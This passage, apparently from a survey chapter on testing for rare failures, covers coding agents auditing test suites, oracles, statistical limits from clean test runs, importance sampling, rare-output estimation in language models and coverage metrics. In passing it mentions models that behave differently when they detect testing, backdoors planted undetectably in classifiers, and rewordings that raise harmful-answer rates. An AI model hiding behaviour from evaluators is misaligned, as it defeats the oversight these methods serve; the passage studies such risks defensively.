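The attack selects the permitted changes that most increase the network's error. The neural solvers in the study performed poorly even after small changes, which suggests that their scores on ordinary test sets had overstated their ability. However, the method searches only near instances that have already been solved. The 2-SAT study of language models avoided that limit by building formulas whose answers follow from their construction, but its generators didn't search for the formulas that were hardest for each model.

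### Coding agents that look for accepted but faulty programs

Language models can also write test inputs for ordinary programs after reading what the programs are supposed to do. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tried this on AtCoder, a programming-competition site that accepts submitted programs if they pass a hidden set of official tests. Developers use such verdicts to train and evaluate AI models that write code, so a faulty program that passes can be used as an example of a correct one.

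The researchers gave a coding agent a problem statement and one correct program, and asked it for up to 50 inputs that would expose as many kinds of mistake as possible. The agent did not see the official tests or the programs that would later be run on its inputs. They did this for 106 problems with five agents, built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and then ran 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted on the inputs.

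The agent based on GPT-5.4 exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%, across 74 problems. Of these, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. All five agents together exposed 906. Many of the inputs that exposed them are tiny. For example, one accepted program that searches for repeated pieces of text returns 0 for the input "aa" instead of 1.

The agents missed faults too. The researchers also used the inputs to test 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected and that crashed or gave a wrong answer on at least one of the study's test sets. The official tests caught 93.6% of these programs, the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. The official tests caught 1,136 programs that the GPT-5.4 agent missed, so the two kinds of test work best together. The comparison leaves out programs whose only fault is being too slow, so it doesn't show how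 well agents find inputs like McIlroy's lists.

In a separate experiment on 24 problems, the first random input caught 65% of the faulty programs that random inputs caught in total, while the agent's first input caught 32% of the agent's total. But from the sixth input on, each of the agent's inputs exposed about six times as many additional faulty programs as each random one. Random inputs can find the easy faults without any search, so a comparison that uses only a few inputs will underrate the agent.

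Running code while writing the tests probably helped, though the agent that did so also used more computation. On 19 recent problems, this agent caught 90% of the known faulty programs with 50 inputs, while the same model caught 67% when it had to answer in one step.

Grouping the 589 programs by nearly identical code left 578 groups, so few were near-copies of one another. Classifying them by problem and type of mistake gave 224 combinations, although a second model often disagreed about the type. Counting failing programs or inputs will usually overstate the number of separate faults. It also can't give a failure rate, because the search selects for inputs that cause failures.

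### Invalid inputs and wrong expected answers

A failure reveals a fault only if the input follows the problem's rules. If a problem allows only graphs without cycles, for example, a program that crashes on a cycle isn't faulty. Xie and colleagues had another model write a validity checker for each problem from the problem statement alone. Across the five agents, 1,094 programs failed only on invalid inputs, compared with 906 real findings, so without the checkers most of the reported faults could have been false alarms.

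The oracle can also be wrong. The expected answer to each input was the majority answer from eight accepted human programs. On one problem, this marked 123 programs as faulty. A vote among 200 accepted programs showed that the eight were wrong, and the researchers withdrew all 123 findings. Larger votes don't always help, because programs can share a mistake. In a second experiment, on another competition site, language models wrote the voting programs, and in 15 cases a wrong answer got more votes than the right one. A program that tried every possibility confirmed the right answer in 13 of these cases, but the inputs in the other two were too large for that.

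Proof can replace some validity checks. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming problems with formal statements of which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct. A language model writes a program that generates random and adversarial inputs, and before anyone uses it, a proof checker must confirm that every input the program can produce is allowed. This guarantee depends on the formal statement being correct, and it doesn't show that the inputs are likely to expose faults.

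The same team tested the oracle by giving it wrong answers. They aimed for ten incorrect outputs for every correct one, made most of the incorrect ones by introducing small faults into correct programs, and checked whether the formal statements rejected them. This exposed 60 incomplete statements. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if it is absent. Its statement had accepted −9 and −8.

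### How the mix and number of tests affect errors

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine random and adversarial inputs in *UniCode*. For each programming problem, a language model writes 20 random inputs, 20 adversarial ones aimed at slow methods and extreme values, and 10 small but tricky corner cases. The researchers get the expected answers for small inputs by running a slow program that tries every possibility. They use those answers to filter faster programs, which then vote on the answers for large inputs. If no answer has a majority, a language model chooses between the top two or the input is dropped.

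On an existing collection of human-written programs, tests with random inputs alone rejected 81.5% of the faulty programs, and tests with the full mix of inputs rejected 86.0%. Some of that gain may come from the extra steps for setting expected answers. When language models were scored on new problems, the random inputs mostly caught mistakes that the other inputs also caught. Dropping the 20 random inputs would have raised Qwen3-235B's score by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for dropping the 10 corner cases.

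Adding more tests had a drawback. The table shows how the number of inputs of each kind affected results on a separate set of programs.

| Random | Adversarial | Corner | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 77.0% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 90.0% | 91.7% |

Each additional test could have a wrong expected answer or an invalid input, which could cause a correct program to fail. If one test in 1,000 has such a fault, a set of 50 contains at least one about 5% of the time, and a set of 120 about 11% of the time. Zheng and colleagues settled on 50 as a compromise. Better oracles would make larger test sets more useful.

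### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search may mean that the system has no serious failures, but the search may have used a poor encoding, a weak optimiser or too small a budget. The defended Go programs resisted many of the old attacks, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat them. Testers should therefore keep searching after they find the first weakness, and search again after each repair.

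Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant failures in a classifier that no efficient test can find by running the classifier. Nobody has deliberately hidden accidental failures, so a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that they are absent. A tester can judge how strong that evidence is by checking whether the same search finds a known fault in an older version of the system.

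## What test results say about the rate of rare failures

Random tests are worse than a search at finding failures. But they draw each input with a known probability, so even a run with no failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

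(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a system that passes 3,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a self-driving car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, its maker would have to drive it 300 million miles without a crash. A single failure during the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

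The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

### What the limit takes for granted

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the inputs come from the right distribution, that the system doesn't change, and that the oracle catches every failure. A structured failure region makes each of these assumptions harder to meet.

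Tests are often not independent because benchmark makers write many prompts from one template, and those prompts tend to pass or fail together. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. In a failure region the correlation can be close to 1, because the shared structure is what causes the failure. If 520 prompts come from 52 templates, and the ten prompts from each template always pass or fail together, there are really only 52 tests. The upper limit then rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

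Published results don't always make clear what counts as one test. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failing prompts rather than failing responses. As Kaur points out, a reader can't work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

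A clean test limits failures in deployment only under some assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. If a tester ran the toy quicksort on shuffled lists and a user sent sorted ones, the limit from the test would be meaningless for that user.

When developers retrain a model or repair a fault, the old version's passes no longer count towards n. If they fix whatever fails and run the same 3,000 tests again, the system will eventually pass them all, whatever its failure rate on other inputs. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may also behave differently in deployment, in which case its test passes don't count towards n either.

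An imperfect oracle raises the limit. If it catches a share s of failures at random, the limit becomes 3/(s × n), so an oracle that catches half of them doubles the limit. The effect can be much worse in a failure region, where the oracle may give the same wrong answer as the system. This can happen when the expected answer comes from a vote among programs that share a fault. In such a region s is zero, and no number of tests with that oracle will reveal the failures.

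### How much a clean benchmark should change anyone's mind

In the July 2026 analysis, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, uses a *likelihood ratio* to measure how strongly a clean result should count as evidence that an AI model is safe. The ratio is the probability of that result if the model is risky, divided by the probability of that result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

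In the main example, a risky model produces harmful outputs at some rate p and an acceptable model at half that rate. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The table gives results for 520 prompts, the number in the safety benchmark AdvBench. The last column shows how likely the model is to be risky given a clean run, if the chance was 50% before the test.

| Risky rate p | Clean run if risky | Clean run if acceptable | Ratio | Chance of being risky |
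|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

So 520 prompts without a failure are strong evidence about harms that a risky model would produce once in 100 answers, but weak evidence about those it would produce once in 1,000. The evidence is weak at the lower rate mainly because a model that fails once in 1,000 answers will usually pass all 520 tests. Even if the acceptable model never failed, instead of failing at half the risky model's rate, the ratio would be 0.59.

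For small p, the logarithm of the ratio is about −np/2, so halving the odds takes about 1.39/p prompts, which is 139 at a rate of 1% and nearly 14,000 at 0.01%. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only when p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The boundary depends on the standard of proof, and requiring a tenfold cut in the odds would raise it to 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the boundary, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

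The standard of proof can depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the ratio should be 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1% and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

A single harmful output among the 520 can raise or lower the odds that the model is risky, depending on how often a risky model produces such outputs. If a risky model's rate is 0.1%, the result multiplies those odds by 1.54. If the rate is 1%, the result cuts them to about 15% of what they were, because a risky model would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one between two and three. This reasoning is sound for the overall rate, but a tester looking for a failure region should still investigate that output, because it may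 lead to many more.

### Attacks that succeed against every system

The same ratio applies to deliberate attacks. Suppose a team's attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against a risky model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. In the example with a rate of 0.1%, about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence.

Now suppose the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model. The ratio is 1 whether the attack succeeds (0.9/0.9) or fails (0.1/0.1), so neither result helps tell the models apart. For example, a prompt that causes the judging program to mark every answer as harmful would have a high success rate but provide no evidence about the model. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and did not measure them.

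To interpret a failed attack, a team needs to know how often the attack would have worked on a model with the weakness and how often on a model without it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on those models. The team must also count 100 prompts as one trial if an expert bases each prompt on the last answer.

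### Sampling failures on purpose

A search finds far more failures than random testing, but it also distorts how common they are. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x under the test distribution and Q(x) its probability under a sampler that favours likely failures. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. After n draws from the sampler, the estimated failure rate is

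(1/n) × the sum over all draws of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose a simulated car crashes on every icy bend and nowhere else, and icy bends make up 1 in 10,000 trips under the test distribution. A sampler that puts half of its trips on icy bends makes them 5,000 times as common, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 (0.0002) of a crash. In 1,000 trips there will be about 500 crashes, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct crash rate. Its typical error is about 3%. Plain random sampling would need around ten million trips to be as accurate.

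*Multilevel splitting* doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are, but it does need a measure of how close each run came to failing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain how it breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. For a car, the measure could be the shortest distance to an obstacle:

P(crash) = P(within 5 m) × P(within 2 m, if within 5 m) × P(within 1 m, if within 2 m) × P(crash, if within 1 m).

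If each factor is 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 10,000. The tester estimates the factors one at a time:

1. Run 1,000 random trips and keep the 100 that came closest to an obstacle.
2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and make random changes to the copies. Reject any change that takes a trip back beyond the distance reached so far, and accept the others at a rate that keeps likely trips more common than unlikely ones.
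3. Repeat from the closest 100 until the trips end in crashes, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Like a search that makes small changes, splitting works badly if near misses don't lead towards failures, as with pigeonhole formulas.

### Learning from weaker versions of a system

Some failures are all or nothing, so a test can't measure how close the system came to failing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, handled these by studying earlier versions of the same system. They trained one program to drive a simulated car and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After training, a typical humanoid controller fell only once in 110,000 attempts, which gave a sampler too few falls to learn from. But the controller had fallen much more often during training, and they used those falls to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure,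 f(x), from each starting position x.

The sampler drew starting positions from the usual distribution and kept each one with a probability of √f(x). It kept a position with a 1% chance of failure 10% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance only 1% of the time. Each failure counted in proportion to 1/√f(x), to cancel the bias. The table shows how many attempts this took.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
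|---|---|---|
| Find one car crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimation counted as successful if the result was within a factor of three of the true rate at least 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the work of finding a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the work of estimating the rate by a factor of only 34. The second reduction was smaller because an estimate has to account for all the ways the humanoid can fall, while a search can stop once it finds the easiest one.

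The method assumes that the final system fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. Training can undermine that assumption. For one humanoid controller, Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting position that had led to a fall during training and saw no falls. The controller had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

### A confident estimate of half the true rate

Suppose the car in the earlier example also crashes whenever low sun shines into its camera, which happens on a different 1 in 10,000 trips. The true crash rate is now 2 in 10,000. If the sampler picks trips with icy bends but none with low sun, its estimate is still 1 in 10,000.

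Running more trips narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000 after 1,000 trips, and from 0.994 to 1.006 in 10,000 after 100,000 trips. Repeated runs give similar estimates, but they are all close to 1 in 10,000, which is half the true rate.

Importance sampling theory rules this case out by requiring Q(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail. A very small Q(x) meets this condition but is hardly better. Suppose the sampler chooses low sun once in a million trips. Each low-sun crash then counts as 0.0001/0.000001, or 100, crashes. A run of 100,000 trips has a 90% chance of including no such crash, which leaves the estimate at 1 in 10,000. If it includes one, the estimate jumps to 11 in 10,000. The average over many runs is correct, but almost every run is wrong by a factor of two or more.

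Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler must have covered all the common kinds of failure, since the estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. The low-sun example shows that most runs can lack this variation even when the sampler has missed a common kind of failure. They also ran the humanoid 20 million times at random and got matching estimates, which is better evidence, but nobody can run enough random tests to check the estimates for much rarer failures.

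A tester can protect against such gaps by drawing half of the trips from the ordinary test distribution. Low sun then appears in about five of 100,000 trips, and each crash counts as at most two crashes. But for a region with a probability of 1 in a billion, the ordinary half is no better than plain random testing.

A well-trained sampler can reach more than one failure region. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) tested one on a pendulum that fails if it swings too far to either side. The sampler learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning and found failures on both sides, while a set of plain random runs found none. However, the pendulum's two failure directions are known in advance, and there is no comparable list of the ways a car in traffic or a language model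 can fail.

### Output probabilities too small to sample

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models with one, two and four layers, which were small enough to let them check their estimates. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token as its next output. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then tested their methods on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, allowing each method about 65,000 inputs.

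Two of the methods used importance sampling, choosing inputs that made the token more likely. Another recorded the internal numbers from which the model computes its output and split each record into two parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

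Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true rate p by

p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. The better importance-sampling method for each model averaged between 1.4 and 1.7. Recombining records averaged between 1.7 and 2.2, and guessing the same rate for every token between 2.5 and 2.6. An estimate scores 1.5 if it is about four times too low or 11 times too high, and 2.6 if it is about five times too low or 36 times too high. The methods beat guessing, but not by a wide margin.

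Even these scores make the raw estimates look somewhat better than they are. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which gives an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those rates in practice, and propose a score that stays finite at zero.

The zeros have the same cause as the missed low-sun crashes, because importance sampling estimates zero whenever it finds no input that triggers the output. When Parulekar and Liu tested the same models, this happened often for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high. They also tried multilevel splitting on the model's internal numbers, which a program can change gradually, unlike words. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. It did as well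 as or better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more. Some of its worst underestimates arose because it samples from an approximate statistical description of the internal numbers that can be wrong about rare values.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an event without finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton mention a program that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability that a random input produces it is clearly about 1 in 2^256.

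Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the probability of rare events without running the network on any inputs. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, roughly how the network's internal values are distributed. With as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. At that rarity, plain sampling did worse than always guessing zero. However, these were simple networks with random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such untrained networks. A trained model's failure regions come largely from the structure it acquires in training, and extending the method to handle that structure may be the hardest step.

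### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of tries

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get both harmless and harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

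Part of the rise may come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless answers will contain at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

To sample fewer answers, the researchers altered each model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per question, too few to confirm much smaller estimates, such as one of 1 in 200 billion. The method may also miss kinds of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives.

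Small changes in wording can greatly change the rate of harmful answers. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A tester who measured only the original question would greatly underestimate how often some rewordings produce harmful answers.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from statistical physics to whole texts. It estimates how often a small model trained to write children's stories produces something very hard to read. The sampler repeatedly cuts a story at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and tends to keep the versions that are harder to read. Unlike many safety failures, readability comes in degrees, so the sampler can move gradually toward the rare texts.

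### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to thousands

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave across a much larger number of queries. They measured the probability that the model misbehaves on each test query and took the ten highest values. They transformed these values so that they would fall roughly on a straight line, then fitted a line and extended it to estimate behavior over more queries.

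Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10^(−6) probability of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^(−4) probability. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

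The main tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For the riskiest query in a deployment, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions.

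A fitted line can only continue a pattern already visible in the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a failure region where the model nearly always misbehaves. A test with 1,000 queries would probably include none of them, so the forecast would be based entirely on other queries. A deployment with 90,000 queries would include about nine queries from the failure region.

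Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They note that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using a model in new ways.

### When users meet the region more often

A system's overall failure rate depends on the share of its inputs that fall in a failure region, just as the image classifier's accuracy depended on how many of a hospital's patients were in the weak subgroup. That share can change while the system stays the same. Suppose a taxi company in the far north buys the car that crashes on icy bends and in low sun. In winter, its cars drive in low sun on 1 trip in 100, while icy bends are as common as in the tests.

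| Source of the figure | Icy bends | Low sun | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler that missed low sun | 1 in 10,000 | never | 100 |
| True rate under the test distribution | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| True rate for the taxi company | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,100 |

The sampler's estimate, which was too low by a factor of two under the test distribution, is too low by a factor of 101 for this company. Even a perfect estimate for the test distribution would be about 50 times too low here.

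A tester who knows about low sun can correct for the change by testing low-sun trips separately. After a repair, 300 low-sun trips without a crash would put an upper limit of about 1% on the crash rate for such trips. If low sun affects 1% of the company's trips, it then adds at most about 1 crash per 10,000 trips to the overall rate. Random testing would need about three million trips to include 300 with low sun.

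The share of queries that fall in a failure region is harder to estimate when people cause failures deliberately. Someone who finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave can send it thousands of times or publish it, so queries that were one in a billion last week may be common today. The failure rate inside the region is then more useful than the overall rate, but testers can measure it only for regions that someone has already identified.

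## What coverage metrics reveal about untested inputs

A tester who hasn't yet identified a failure region needs some idea of which inputs the tests have left out. A *coverage metric* measures what share of a written list of situations the test set has exercised.

For a sorting program, the tester might list five kinds of input: shuffled lists, sorted lists, reversed lists, organ-pipe lists and lists with few distinct values. A thousand shuffled lists cover one of the five kinds, or 20%. Adding one sorted list raises coverage to 40% and exposes the toy quicksort's weakness. If the tester had listed the program's lines of code instead, a single shuffled list of 1,000 items would execute every line of the toy quicksort, and coverage would reach 100% without a sorted list.

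A coverage figure depends on which situations someone chose to list, so it doesn't account for those nobody thought of. Coverage and the number of failures found both tend to rise as tests are added, so they can rise together even if the list is useless. A metric is informative only if, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage find more distinct failures.

### Code coverage

Coverage metrics usually measure how much of a program's code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and decision coverage is the share of branches they take. A test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a warning. But running a faulty line is often not enough to expose the fault. For example, every test of a function that compares two integers by subtracting one from the other runs the faulty subtraction, but the answer is wrong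 only when the numbers are far enough apart for the subtraction to overflow.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests, 1,000 of each size. To measure how well each subset found faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. They counted how many of these copies, called mutants, each subset detected.

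When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test subsets, coverage and the number of mutants caught rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. The correlation fell every time they compared only subsets of equal size. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of code coverage gave much the same results, because subsets that covered more statements also covered more branches. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but shouldn't be a target.

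Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers rarely build a test set by drawing a fixed number of tests at random. Correlations at a fixed size can also be low for a purely statistical reason. Suppose 23 tests in a large pool can expose a certain fault, and a researcher draws 10% of the pool. The chance of drawing at least one of the 23 is 1 − 0.9^23, or 91%. Nearly every set finds the fault, which limits how strongly even a perfect measure of test quality can correlate with detection. For one real fault like this, the highest possible correlation was 0.56. This limit matters most in studies of one fault at a time, and less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of mutants together.

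Chen and colleagues then built test sets in a way closer to how developers work. For each of 231 real faults, they went through the existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered code that the earlier ones had missed. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the resulting sets with random sets of equal size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault, so code coverage does help when a tester uses it to choose the next test.

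Coverage stops helping once the tests have covered all the code they can reach. The best results came from switching at that point to choosing tests that caught new mutants. Coverage was also a poor guide to which tests to discard. When Chen and colleagues took test sets that had found a fault and kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, the smaller sets were much less likely to find the fault.

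### Combinations of features

*Combinatorial coverage* uses a list of input features instead of lines of code. Suppose a tester describes a driving scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, ice, low sun and a cyclist ahead. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. But the 20 features form only 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 760 pairs of values. Eight tests can cover them all:

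1. In one test, every feature is "no".
2. For the other seven tests, the tester gives each feature its own set of four in which it is "yes". There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is more than enough for 20 features.

Ice and low sun, for example, each appear in four tests out of seven. These two sets of four must overlap, so at least one test has both. The sets are different but equally large, so at least one test has ice without low sun, and another has low sun without ice. The all-"no" test has neither. The same reasoning applies to every other pair.

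Covering pairs makes sense if most failures depend on only a few features. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read fault reports for several kinds of software and worked out how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. At most two conditions were needed for 97% of the failures in medical devices, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No failure in the study needed more than six. These counts include only reported failures, so they may omit some that need an unusual combination of many conditions.

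When each feature's two values are equally likely, random tests do nearly as well as the planned set. A random test has a 1 in 4 chance of containing a given pair of values, so eight of them miss it with probability 0.75^8, or about 10%. They therefore cover about 90% of the 760 pairs on average, and 40 random tests would almost certainly cover them all. The planned set has a much larger advantage when some values are rare. If ice and low sun each occur independently on 1 trip in 10,000, they coincide on 1 trip in 100 million. Random trips would hardly ever include both, but at least one of the eight planned tests does.

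The evidence from conventional software may not carry over to a learned model. A conventional program tends to treat all inputs with the same relevant conditions alike because they follow the same branch of the code, so one test per combination of conditions is often enough. Models are less consistent; in Google's test of questions that most people find easy, when a strong model failed any of four questions requiring the same skill, it usually failed only one.

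A model's answer can also depend on many features, because a neural network adds up many small influences. Suppose a model fails whenever at least 15 of the 20 features are "yes". This happens in 21,700 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or about 2%, but no set of fewer than 15 values is enough to cause a failure. If the tester spreads the "yes" values evenly over the seven tests, each test has 11 or 12 of them. The tests then cover all 760 pairs of values, and the model passes every test.

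### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly the same lines of code run for every input, while the numbers inside the network change. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier units into one output. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four of them exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one above it and reduces coverage to 17%.

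A neuron coverage percentage means little by itself because it can vary widely with the choice of network and threshold. *DeepXplore* reports that the 10,000 images in a standard test of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to show that ordinary test sets leave much of a network unexercised. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons.

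Researchers responded with more detailed lists of what tests should cover. One metric records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides that range into perhaps 1,000 sections, and counts how many the tests reach. Others count outputs that fall outside the range. As evidence for these metrics, researchers showed that coverage rose when they added *adversarial* images, which they had altered slightly to fool the network.

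Adding almost any images to a test set would raise its coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary photographs, which covered 58.5% of the sections in one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

One study compared test sets of equal size, each a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, on nine combinations of network and dataset. Sets with higher neuron coverage generally did not contain a larger share of failing inputs. *Surprise coverage* was a better indicator of failures. An input's surprise is how far the network's internal values for it differ from those for the training data, and surprise coverage counts how many different levels of surprise a test set includes. One version had at least a moderate correlation with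 the share of failing inputs in more than half of the nine cases.

That result may partly reflect how the researchers produced the failures. Altering an image to fool a network can produce unusual internal values in the network, while a natural photograph that the network misreads may produce fairly normal ones. The share of failing inputs also doesn't measure the number of distinct failures, since 500 altered images may all exploit one weakness.

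Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately raising neuron coverage. They modified two standard programs for generating adversarial images so that the images also activated more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and attack success, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage was associated with less natural images.

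*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested why earlier studies looked more promising. Those studies searched for adversarial inputs while raising coverage, and they probably found failures because of the search rather than the increased coverage.

### Features from an image generator

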